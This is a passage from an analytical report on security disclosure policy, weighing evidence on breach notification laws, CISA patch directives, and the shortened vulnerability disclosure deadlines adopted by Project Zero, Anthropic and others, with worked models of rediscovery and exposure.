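The SEC's four-day rule is the shortest American deadline for telling the public, but it covers every listed company, so researchers have no control group. Paul Hastings counted 60% more incident disclosures in the rule's first ten months than in the same period of 2023, when there were 30. Companies made 78% of the disclosures within eight days of discovery. The rule probably sped up announcements, though more attacks or greater caution among lawyers could explain part of the increase in disclosures. The law firm Debevoise (2024) reviewed the first 11 filings and found that companies were announcing incidents before analysing the financial effects.

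The evidence on whether faster reporting improves security is mostly anecdotal. *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, draws on Nate Low's interviews with more than a dozen security chiefs, lawyers and officials during the first year of the four-day rule. They agreed that boards were paying more attention, and one security chief had used the rule to get a larger budget. Low found no evidence that the rule had increased security investment in general, and another interviewee's team was spending much of its time answering auditors. So few volunteers cannot represent thousands of listed companies, but their accounts do not support the claim that a four-day deadline improves defences.

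A better argument for shorter windows is that they help victims. In surveys cited by Romanosky and colleagues, people who discovered fraud sooner lost less money, so a notification letter should help more after 30 days than after 60. How much more depends on when thieves use the data, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

States that recently replaced vague standards with fixed deadlines may provide new evidence. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) describes a move towards specific deadlines in 2025, although most states still do not set one. New York adopted a 30-day limit in December 2024, and California's took effect in January 2026. Researchers could compare notices to residents of these states with notices elsewhere, before and after the change. They should count from the date of the break-in, which investigators often establish from logs,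 because companies can move the date of discovery. If the time from discovery to notice fell by 20 days but the time from break-in to notice did not change, the deadline would have changed only the recorded date of discovery.

The vague standard of "unreasonable delay" is harder to evaluate. Yahng (2025), in *Avoiding the Siren Call of the Clock*, points out that courts and scholars have barely examined what the phrase means, so companies in different states may be working to very different limits under the same words. Godfrey (2026), in *Delayed Breach Notifications Draw Intensifying Scrutiny from State Attorneys General*, warns that a late notice can now create risks for a company comparable to those of the breach itself. Any study of the new deadlines will have to separate their effect from that of more active enforcement by state attorneys general.

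### When notices become routine

Breach notification laws rely on embarrassment, which is strongest when breaches are unusual. A company stands out when it is the only one among its competitors to announce a theft, but not when they have all announced five in a year. If AI makes intrusions more common, each notice will probably have less effect on customers, investors and managers.

The faded benefit after 2010 and the harm from low-risk notices fit this prediction but don't prove it. A direct test would take people who received equally serious notices and compare those who had received no others that year with those who had received several. Credit bureaus know which of them then froze their credit. If 10% of the first group and 4% of the second did so, the extra notices would have reduced the protection by more than half.

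Routine disclosure can still work when it lets people compare organisations. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their toxic emissions every year. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, who found that the companies whose share prices fell most after the figures were published later cut their emissions the most. They also cite research showing that restaurants became cleaner, and fewer people fell ill, after the authorities made hygiene scores public. Customers could compare these scores before choosing where to eat, while a breach letter describes one event and arrives after the harm.

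Very little of the evidence on breach victims applies to flaws that AI finds. People whose records were stolen can freeze their credit, but customers told of an unfixed flaw can often do nothing except stop using the product. Notices about flaws help most when they tell people to install an existing fix.

The evidence on companies carries over better, provided that regulators publish the share of reported flaws still unfixed after a set time rather than the total count. Suppose one vendor receives 200 reports in a year and has 10 still unfixed after 90 days, while another receives 20 and has 12 unfixed. The first vendor would look ten times worse by total count, but its unfixed share is 5%, compared with 60% for the second. Managers can lower that share only by fixing flaws faster or rejecting more reports, so someone outside the company would have to check the rejections.

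Murciano-Goroff's results suggest that even a well-chosen figure would have a modest effect, and mostly on large companies. It would do little for volunteer projects, which have no share price and few paying customers to lose. Curl's maintainers were willing to leave reports unread for a month, and their users stayed. A software company could respond to an unflattering figure by hiring more engineers, but publishing one about a volunteer project could drive away the people who write its fixes.

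## Whether deadlines have made vendors and operators fix faster

Breach notices put pressure on a company after its customers' data has been exposed. Disclosure and installation deadlines apply earlier, when there is still time to fix the flaw. Vendors have met most of the disclosure deadlines that finders set, and operators have fixed the flaws on an official list sooner than other flaws. It is less clear that the deadlines caused this, because experts had also checked these flaws carefully or attackers were already using them.

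### Why a vendor left alone patches late

A vendor pays for the whole repair but bears only part of the harm that delay does to users, through complaints and lost sales. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this difference in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In the model, a quick repair costs the vendor more than a slow one, and users lose something each day because an attacker may already know the flaw. The vendor therefore waits longer than is best for everyone together. Publication raises users' losses sharply, and the vendor's share rises with them, so a vendor that expects publication on a fixed date has a reason to finish before it.

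Suppose, using invented numbers, that a repair costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes, so a 60-day fix costs $60,000 and a 30-day fix costs $120,000. Until the fix comes out, users together lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses.

| Disclosure deadline | Vendor releases the fix | Repair cost | Users' losses | Total |
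|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 38 | $95,000 | $110,000 | $205,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor releases its fix on Day 120, when waiting another day would save it $250 in repair costs but add $250 to its share of the losses. Total repair costs and losses are lowest if the fix comes on Day 60. A 60-day deadline achieves this because each day of lateness would cost the vendor $2,500. With a 30-day deadline, the vendor is eight days late because speeding up the last few days of work would cost it more than missing the date. Every attacker knows the flaw during those eight days, and the total is higher than with no deadline.

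Nobody knows these amounts for a real flaw, so the model can't determine whether 90 days is right. It does show that a deadline works on vendors who bear enough of the losses themselves. If a vendor's share were close to zero, as it may be for a volunteer with no sales to lose, publication would hurt users and barely change the date of the fix.

Arora and colleagues also let the quality of the patch vary and found that longer secrecy does not always lead to a better patch. In another version of the model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. Publication then does less damage, which allows a shorter deadline.

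### What publication did to repair times

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the prediction on flaws from the early 2000s, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. They estimated that publishing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch rose from 1% to 2.5%, the time needed to patch half of such flaws would fall from about 69 days to about 28. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than companies.

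In the raw data, by contrast, published flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about, according to a plot of the researchers' shared figures on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code (2016). The most likely explanation is that finders more often kept dangerous flaws private, and vendors fixed dangerous flaws first. The estimate of two and a half times depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences. They could adjust for recorded severity, but not for everything that led a finder to publish.

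They also measured the effect of publication, which is not quite the effect of a deadline. When a vendor hurries after publication, its users are exposed while it works on the fix. A good deadline uses the threat of publication to get the flaw fixed first, ideally leaving the finder with nothing dangerous to publish.

Legal pressure may have a similar effect. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors patched faster under pressure from legislation. Vendors also patched flaws that exposed or altered data faster than flaws that only took a service offline.

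### Project Zero's record under the 90-day rule

According to Willis (2020), Google set up Project Zero in 2014, and for its first five years the team used its deadline mainly to make vendors develop patches faster. The security company Sophos, citing the team's figures, wrote that between February 2015 and July 2019 vendors met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws the team reported, and that the figure had reached 97.7% by January 2020.

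Schoen (2022), writing for the team, published a fuller record of the 376 flaws it reported under the 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021. Vendors could ask for 14 extra days if a fix was on the way. Of the 346 fixed flaws in his main table, 294 were fixed by Day 90, 34 in the next 14 days and 18 later. Another eight had passed their deadline without a fix, and vendors had declined to fix 14.

| Vendor | Fixed by Day 90 | Average days to fix, 2019 | Average days to fix, 2021 |
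|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 73 of 84 | 71 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 61 of 80 | 85 | 76 |
| Google | 53 of 56 | 49 | 53 |
| Linux | 24 of 25 | 32 | 15 |
| All vendors | 294 of 346 | 67 | 52 |

The overall average fix time fell by 15 days in two years, but much of the fall came from a changing group of smaller vendors, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen warns that this may reflect which products the researchers chose to examine. For the four vendors in the table, the average fell only from 68 days to 62 when the number of flaws from each is held at its 2019 level. The 2021 averages for Linux and Apple are also based on only five and eleven flaws.

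The model fits some vendors' averages better than others. On average, Microsoft finished close to the 90-day limit, and it needed the extra 14 days for 15 of its 80 flaws, as one would expect if the deadline was making it fix faster. Schoen attributes this to Microsoft releasing updates once a month. Linux developers took 25 days on average, so the limit is very unlikely to have sped them up.

Writing a fix took much less time than releasing it, at least in web browsers, where outsiders can see when the code changes. For 75 browser flaws, developers took an average of 9 days to put a fix into the public code and another 37 to release it to users. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, release took 61 days. A shorter deadline therefore mostly puts pressure on testing and release schedules, which a company can change more easily than it can find skilled engineers. The wait for release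 was also dangerous because attackers could read the fix before users could install it.

Deadlines can also encourage incomplete fixes, because a vendor that blocks one way of reaching a flaw has met its deadline even if another way stays open. Maddie Stone of Google found that a quarter of the previously unknown flaws that attackers used in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. In 2020 Project Zero began to withhold technical details for the full 90 days even when a fix came early, partly so that vendors would test their patches properly. A further change, described in Willis (2021), gave users 30 days to install a fix before the details came out. The team dropped this allowance in November 2026.

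The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody outside the vendors knows how long they took to fix flaws reported by others in the same years. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may have handled Project Zero's reports faster both because publication was a real threat and because they trusted the team's work. The data cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the reports' quality.

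### Governments that invited reports

Many public bodies had no address where outsiders could report flaws, and some researchers feared prosecution if they tried. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in September 2020, required each federal civilian agency to publish a policy that told outsiders how to report flaws and promised not to take legal action against people who acted in good faith. Within two years, the policies had to cover every agency system accessible from the internet. CISA suggested that agencies acknowledge a report within three business days, assess it within seven days and resolve it within 90.

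CISA also set up a shared platform, where a contractor sorts the reports before agencies see them. From July 2021 to the end of 2022, researchers reported about 1,300 valid flaws, and agencies fixed about 1,100. In 2023 they reported about 1,100 more, and agencies fixed almost 900. Over the whole period the platform received more than 12,000 reports, and about one in five was valid.

Agencies fixed about 82% of the valid flaws, while maintainers had fixed about 12% of those that Anthropic had reported by November 2026. The agencies had an easier job. About 50 of them were using the platform by the end of 2023, so each received fewer than two valid flaws a month on average, and the contractor had already discarded the other four-fifths of the reports. The agencies were also repairing their own websites, where a fix works as soon as someone installs it on the server. These totals show that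 agencies could keep up with a small number of screened reports, but not whether they became faster. The directive requires agencies to report the median time they take to validate a flaw and to repair it, and yearly figures for both would answer that question better than counts of reports.

Article 12 of NIS2 requires each EU member state to name one CSIRT as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator helps finders, including anonymous ones, reach the right vendor, and negotiates a publication date when a flaw affects several companies. The article sets no fixed deadline for vendors. By contrast, a 2013 guideline from the Dutch national cybersecurity centre suggested deadlines of 60 days for software flaws and six months for hardware flaws.

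In a 2022 survey, ENISA found that only four EU member states (Belgium, France, Lithuania and the Netherlands) had a national disclosure policy. Four more were about to adopt one, ten were working on it, and nine had not begun. The survey did not measure how quickly vendors fixed flaws. A useful study would compare vendors' repair times in countries that adopted policies early with those in countries that waited, although a vendor that sells across the EU may handle reports the same way in every country.

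### The list of exploited flaws

Operators, unlike vendors, start with a fix that already exists and must find time to install it. American agencies have worked under installation deadlines since 2015, when a directive gave them 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet. Officials later said that the average time to fix such flaws had fallen from 149 days to 20. But officials had also begun scanning the agencies' systems and sending them regular lists of unfixed flaws, so some of the improvement may have come from agencies learning about flaws they had not known they had.

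Directive 22-01, issued in 2021, shifted the focus from severe flaws to exploited ones and created CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list. By default, agencies had two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months to fix those with identifiers from before 2021. CISA (2021) strongly recommended that private businesses and state and local governments give priority to the same flaws, but the directive did not bind them.

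CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities started with almost 300 flaws, according to *CISA Releases Catalog of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Along With a Plan for Remediation* (2021), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. By 5 December 2026, the list held 1,814, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

Operators fix listed flaws sooner. In 2023 CISA reported that agencies repaired them nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems facing the internet. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security by scanning the internet, published a comparison in 2024 that covered organisations of all kinds. Half of the listed flaws it tracked were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws.

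These two groups differ in more than whether they are on the list. A flaw that attackers are using also gets news coverage, vendor warnings and questions from the board, so operators would probably have hurried to fix it even without CISA. Comparing agencies with private companies is more informative, because both can read the list but only agencies have to meet its due dates. Bitsight found agencies 56% more likely than other organisations to meet them. Agencies may differ in other ways, such as having CISA scan their systems, but a gap of that size suggests that the obligation had an effect beyond that of the information.

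The obligation worked without fines. SecurityWeek notes that the 2021 directive made agencies report the status of listed flaws but did not penalise those that missed the dates. Regular reporting to a central agency may have been enough, since agency heads do not want to rank last. A company with no such supervisor has less reason to meet the dates.

### The patch gap in 2026

Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA officials cited in remarks that CyberScoop published. An organisation with 10,000 laptops hasn't fully fixed a flaw if one laptop remains unpatched, but the same standard applied in both years, so it doesn't explain the fall.

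Attackers need much less than 43 days. VulnCheck found that about 29% of the flaws first exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their public identifier appeared. Even an operator that installed every update on the day of release might have been too late for these. For the rest, Silvanovich's assumption that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack is cautious, but an operator that takes six weeks to install a patch is unsafe even under much milder assumptions.

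Another weakness of the 2021 directive was that its deadlines started running only after attackers had used a flaw on someone, so it protected only later victims.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a replacement, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, and cited the possibility that AI would further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The new directive sets the deadline by asking four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each system:

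- Can people outside the agency reach the system over the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions, so an agency only has to work out whether the system is exposed. The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to five outcomes. A guide from the security company Tenable, *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), describes them in the most detail.

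| Example | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Listed flaw that gives total control | 3 days, with a search for signs of an intruder |
| Unlisted flaw on an exposed system that an attacker could automate to gain total control | 3 days |
| Most other listed flaws | 14 days |
| Unlisted flaw on an internal system that an attacker could automate to gain partial control | 60 days |
| Flaw for which all four answers are the mildest | Next scheduled major upgrade |

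The deadline changes if the facts change. An agency may get more time if it disconnects a server from the internet, and it gets less time if the flaw is added to the list.

The second row is the most important change, because it allows a deadline to begin before anyone has been attacked. Suppose the power supplier had agreed in a contract to follow the directive, and attackers could automate an attack on the file-transfer flaw that gave them total control. If the three days ran from the release of the update on Day 50, the supplier would have had to install it by Day 53, the day the attacker got in. Under the old directive, CISA could not have listed the flaw until evidence of an attack surfaced on Day 55. If CISA had then listed it on Day 56, the supplier would have had two weeks to install the update, until Day 70.

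The search for intruders might have helped the supplier's customers even if the update had come too late. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes guidance under which agencies should finish their analysis within 72 hours of the listing and, before they install the patch, save evidence that would be lost when a machine loses power. If the supplier had followed this guidance, it would probably have found the strange account by Day 59 instead of Day 70. Ohio's 45 days run from discovery, so the deadline for letters to customers would have moved from Day 115 to Day 104. An installation deadline can also speed up incident reports by making operators look for intruders when an intrusion is most likely.

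The full timelines apply from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by then. CISA has already been setting short deadlines. Of the seven due dates still ahead on 5 December, three fell three days after the flaw was listed and four fell 14 days after. In late October, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web (DiMolfetta, 2026).

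Some doubt that three days is enough. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. The firm advises government contractors, whose next contracts may include these deadlines. Its second criticism is stronger, because operators most need instructions when attackers are exploiting a flaw that has no patch. Operators can still switch off or disconnect the affected program, and a rule could include those instructions.

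### What happens to the rest of the queue

The deadlines with the best records covered very few flaws. Project Zero reported 376 in three years, or about one every three days across all vendors. Microsoft received 96 of them, fewer than three a month. In 2025, CISA added about one flaw to its list for every 200 new CVE entries. Both sets of flaws also had to meet a strict standard before a deadline applied. CISA required evidence of an attack, and Project Zero's policy still assumes that vendors can reproduce the reported flaws and that the reports describe the danger accurately. Silvanovich considers it reasonable for vendors to treat low-quality reports differently.

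In 2019 the research firm Cyentia and the security company Kenna found that a typical organisation, large or small, fixed about one in ten of its open flaws each month. If repair capacity is roughly constant, fixing one flaw sooner delays the others.

Fixing urgent flaws first delays all the others, and the delay grows slowly at first and then very fast as more flaws are marked urgent. Suppose a team can fix ten flaws a week and has 100 waiting. A new flaw that joins the back of the queue will wait 10 weeks. If one urgent flaw arrives every week and goes straight to the front, the wait for an ordinary flaw rises to about 11 weeks. With five urgent flaws a week it rises to 20 weeks, and with eight to 50. With ten, the team never reaches the ordinary flaws, and because every flaw it works on is urgent, the label no longer helps it decide which to fix first.

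By this reasoning, the 2021 directive took little work to follow because its list was short. The 2026 directive tries to make time for its three-day class by explicitly letting agencies postpone other work, which the 2021 directive did not allow for anything on its list. CyberScoop reported that in a trial count at one large agency, 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day class and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An agency with those proportions gains far more time from the deferrals than it spends on the urgent class. However, one agency may not be typical, and three days of weekend work are a greater burden than the same hours spread over a month.

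Postponing a fix has its own risk, because an ordinary flaw becomes urgent as soon as attackers start to use it, and the organisations that put it off are then all exposed at once. CISA's rule shortens the deadline on the day a flaw is listed, but that is too late for whoever was attacked first. An agency can reduce this risk by checking how many of the flaws it postponed later joined the list. If very few did, the sorting works, but if one in 20 did, the 60% was too high.

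Nobody has measured how deadlines affect the other flaws in vendors' queues. Project Zero's record from 2019 to 2021 contains only the flaws that had priority, so it cannot show whether vendors are right to fear neglecting more serious ones. Vendors hold the missing data. Schoen asked them in 2022 to publish their average repair times for all outside reports, and any vendor that objects to a shorter deadline could support its case by doing so.

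The number of urgent flaws is now growing. By 0dayNews' count, 75 listed flaws fell due in the 60 days before 5 December 2026, compared with about 40 at the 2025 rate. The list is still short beside the tens of thousands of flaws published each year, and an organisation that spends a twentieth of its repair time on listed flaws can absorb the increase. An organisation that already spends half its repair time on them cannot, and could meet shorter due dates only by hiring people, automating installation or running less software.

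## How far to shorten the time before a flaw is made public

Operators cannot install a fix until a vendor has written it. In November 2026, two prominent finders of flaws decided to give vendors less time to write fixes. On 13 November, Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would stop granting extra days and publish every flaw on a fixed date. Three days later, Anthropic cut its 90-day deadline by half or more in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

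Other companies have kept looser arrangements. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline, and no later version appears to have replaced it. Red Hat, which sells and supports Linux, publishes each flaw on a date agreed with the other parties.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | No fixed time; usually when the vendor agrees | Until the agreed date |
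| If a fix comes early | Details still come out on the set date | Full details wait until 30 days after the fix | Usually still needs the vendor's consent | Fix and details come out together |
| If attackers use the flaw or the secret leaks | 7 days if exploited; may publish at once if others already have | 7 days if exploited, with 7 more on request | May publish without consent | Publishes at once after a leak |
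| Extra time | Rare exceptions, such as flaws in processor chips | 14 days if a fix is under way; longer for systems that are hard to fix | Open-ended | By agreement |

If a vendor releases a fix on Day 25, Project Zero would publish the technical details on Day 30 under the 2028 rule, while Anthropic would wait until Day 55. The extra 25 days help users only if attackers need the published details, and Silvanovich thinks attackers no longer need them.

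The evidence on how far to shorten the wait is mixed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared what AI systems have been shown to do with a decade of public records. Mythos Preview could write browser exploits from public fixes within hours. But in 2026 public exploit code first appeared a median of five days after a flaw's CVE entry, up from one or two days between 2020 and 2025. Attackers don't publish their best exploits, so these records may miss the fastest ones. Anthropic's 30-day wait probably still protects users from less capable attackers.

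### Opposite conclusions from the same trend

Silvanovich's main reason for the change is that AI has made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. She also says Project Zero now finds too many flaws to keep negotiating with vendors over whether each one is fixed and whether it qualifies for a 14-day grace period. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they will no longer affect the publication date. A vendor that protects users by switching off a feature therefore won't have to argue that this counts as a fix, but a vendor that needs two more days won't get them.

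Anthropic argues that the old 90-day norm was based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. It believes both are now wrong.

The evidence that fixes have become faster is weak. In the records Lbath and colleagues examined, the median time from report to fix has not changed noticeably since 2016. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from the first half of 2026 to repair six complicated flaws. The models' fixes often left some routes to a flaw open or changed how the program behaved. Newer models are probably better, and most flaws are simpler than these six, but a maintainer still has to check each fix.

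Anthropic has also not enforced the deadline it is replacing. Some high- and critical-severity flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago are still secret, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days before it publishes them. Maintainers feel little pressure from a deadline that the finder often lets pass, so the January publications may affect their behaviour more than the new deadlines do.

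OpenAI expected the same growth in AI discovery but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which introduced its policy, it reasoned that its models would find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which could take longer to fix. It did not discuss the risk that someone else would find them in the meantime. By October 2026, OpenAI had met that risk in its own work. It described two months of private preparation to fix flaws in PHP that the security company Wiz had also found independently.

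The open-ended policy also leaves vendors unsure when a flaw will be made public. OpenAI may publish without consent if it thinks a maintainer is unlikely to act, or if it sees a public interest in doing so. A maintainer with 30 reports cannot tell which one OpenAI will publish first.

Red Hat defends a slower process on different grounds. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process run by people who trust each other. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), which appears to be a Spanish version of her post, says specialists are still needed to confirm a finding, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and advise operators. Red Hat's Vincent Danen, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits “Minus Seven Days”*, adds that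 good defences can give operators time by blocking an attack before the patch arrives.

Trust among an embargo's members does not stop an outsider from finding the flaw independently. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) points out that outsiders were breaking embargoes this way long before AI. In open-source projects, even preparations during an embargo can reveal the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes embargoes less effective.

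Linux maintainers have shortened the deadline the most. According to Lbath and colleagues, they now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, which amounts to a deadline of zero days.

### How likely a second finder is

The case for shorter deadlines depends on how often other people rediscover a flaw, and published estimates differ widely. The best-known low estimate is 5.7% a year. If the chance is the same every day, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or 1.4%. If instead other people rediscover half of all flaws within 90 days, the chance by Day *t* is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/90). The table compares both assumptions with measurements from Google's Android system.

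| Rate | By Day 30 | By Day 45 | By Day 60 | By Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year, same chance every day | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Android flaws, 2016–2017, measured | About 13% | No figure | 14% | 20% |
| Half within 90 days, same chance every day | 21% | 29% | 37% | 50% |

If the vendor finishes in time, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents rediscovery of about 1 flaw in 100 at the low rate and about 29 in 100 at the high rate.

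The 5.7% comes from a study by the research organisation RAND, which Ablon summarised in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The study covered 207 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016, and counted how many of the underlying flaws other people found and made public. It could not count flaws that another attacker found and kept secret, so the true rate was higher. The study also measured rediscovery within 90 days and found 0.87%, compared with the 1.4% expected if the rate were constant. The difference may be due to chance, because there were so few exploits in any one quarter.

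Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery among more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Someone else had also found 12.7% of the flaws, ranging from 10.8% in Chrome to 21.9% in Android. The three authors also cite Andy Ozment's earlier estimate of just under 8% for Microsoft's products. The Android figures for Days 60 and 90 come from an earlier version of the study, which Schneier summarised in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*.

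RAND studied flaws in a private collection, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws in popular products that many people were searching at once, often for rewards. Flaws that AI finds in widely used open-source code are closer to the second group.

Herr and colleagues also found that, for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. Vendors' fixes may explain part of this clustering, since nobody can report a flaw again once a fix is out. If the rest reflects when people find the same flaw, a 30-day deadline comes too late to prevent most rediscoveries, but it can still reduce the time an attacker has to exploit the flaw.

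Nobody seems to have published a comparable rediscovery rate for 2026. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising but gives no number. Garrity's 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them also suggest a rise, as does one PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks. But these are individual examples, and people are more likely to notice when a flaw is found twice than when it isn't.

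A test by the company Echo comes closer to a measurement. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran three models on the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 possible flaws left after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) describes a separate report by Contrast Security, in which AI security tools agreed on only 5% of findings.

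A finder needs to know how likely it is that a flaw on its own list is also on someone else's, and by that measure these results show more rediscovery than they first appear to. Echo's three models produced 143 entries (100 flaws found by one model, 20 by two and one by all three). Of these, 43 (30%) were also on another model's list. That is higher than the 12.7% of 2017, even though each model was compared with only two others.

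The 30% cannot go straight into the table, because Echo ran all three models on the same code and did not measure rediscovery over time. The high rate is plausible for a popular project that dozens of people scan every month, but even 5.7% a year may be too high for an obscure library that nobody else has looked at. Anthropic could replace much of this guesswork by publishing how often maintainers say they already had a report of the same flaw, and how many days apart the two reports were.

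### What publication exposes

When a finder publishes an unfixed flaw, attackers can learn of it. The harm depends on how many flaws are still unfixed at the deadline, and the records Lbath and colleagues collected suggest that many would be. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows vendors 120 days. In every year since 2016, the median fix has taken between 96 and 119 days, so more than half of the flaws were still unfixed after 90 days.

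Linux kernel maintainers left 74% of the bugs reported by syzbot, an automated tester, unfixed after 90 days. Chrome's developers are quicker, but in 2026 they took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, so a 30-day deadline would have expired before most of the fixes. By November, maintainers had fixed about a quarter of the flaws in the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed, counting reports of every age.

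One way to compare the two dangers is to count the days on which an attacker knows about a flaw and no fix exists. Every attacker knows about a flaw once it is published, but before then only those who have found it independently do. The table gives the average number of such days per flaw under three assumptions about rediscovery. The middle column assumes that one in ten people who rediscover a flaw is an attacker, because most are honest researchers, but that figure is invented.

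| Deadline and outcome | 5.7% found again in a year, all by attackers | Half found again within 90 days, one finder in ten an attacker | Half found again within 90 days, every finder an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days; vendor fixes on Day 90 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 25.1 |
| 30 days; vendor fixes on Day 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 30 days; nine in ten fixed on Day 30, the rest on Day 60 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
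| 30 days; vendor still fixes on Day 90 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 63.2 |

The shorter deadline is better in every column if the vendor meets it, but much worse in every column if the vendor's pace doesn't change, because then its only effect is to tell attackers 60 days sooner. A shorter deadline can reduce this exposure only by getting the flaw fixed sooner. The rediscovery rate determines how much each day gained is worth, and so how many missed deadlines are tolerable.

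If flaws that miss the date do so by a month, the break-even point is about 2% in the first column, 9% in the second and 73% in the third. Vendors left about a fifth of the flaws Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021 unfixed at Day 90, so it would be optimistic to expect them to fix nine in ten by Day 30. The case for 30 days therefore currently depends on attackers making up a large share of the second finders, or on vendors becoming much faster before 2028.

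The calculation wrongly treats all days of exposure as equal. Publication brings in many attackers at once, but it also alerts users, who can then disconnect the product. Most published flaws never attract an attack. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports the 1% figure from VulnCheck's research. However, most published flaws already have a fix, and attackers may take more interest in those that don't.

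Some flaws cannot be fixed sooner, however short the deadline. On the oss-sec mailing list, Shephard (2026) described a flaw in cloud software that he considers critical, but any fix could break many badly configured systems. Anthropic will agree a separate timeline with the vendor for flaws in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products follow. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, and expects to do so again on rare occasions.

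### Whether severity should set the date

Project Zero will give every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. Vendors may reasonably choose to leave minor flaws unfixed, she adds, but attackers can still find them.

This is right about discovery, but the expected damage depends on both the chance that an attacker finds the flaw and the harm it would allow. A vendor that can fix only one of two equally discoverable flaws this month should fix the one that gives an attacker control of the machine. Project Zero can ignore differences in severity partly because it reports only substantially severe flaws. Anthropic reports thousands of flaws of every kind, and a single deadline would give maintainers no order for fixing them.

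Tiers are difficult to use because somebody has to assign each flaw to one. Open Source Security (2026) describes how a low rating lets a company delay or skip a repair, while a researcher seeking prestige wants to find critical flaws. AI models also make rating errors. In Echo's test, the models rated 45% of the findings high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation. One model rated a flaw critical, another rated it high, and the third classed it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it low after testing.

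Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about a flaw's severity. A maintainer who lowers a rating from high to medium gains 15 days. If half of all flaws have a second finder within 90 days, those 15 days raise the chance of rediscovery from 21% to 29%. That modest added risk is worth accepting to avoid an argument over every report, but a vendor could easily exploit the policy.

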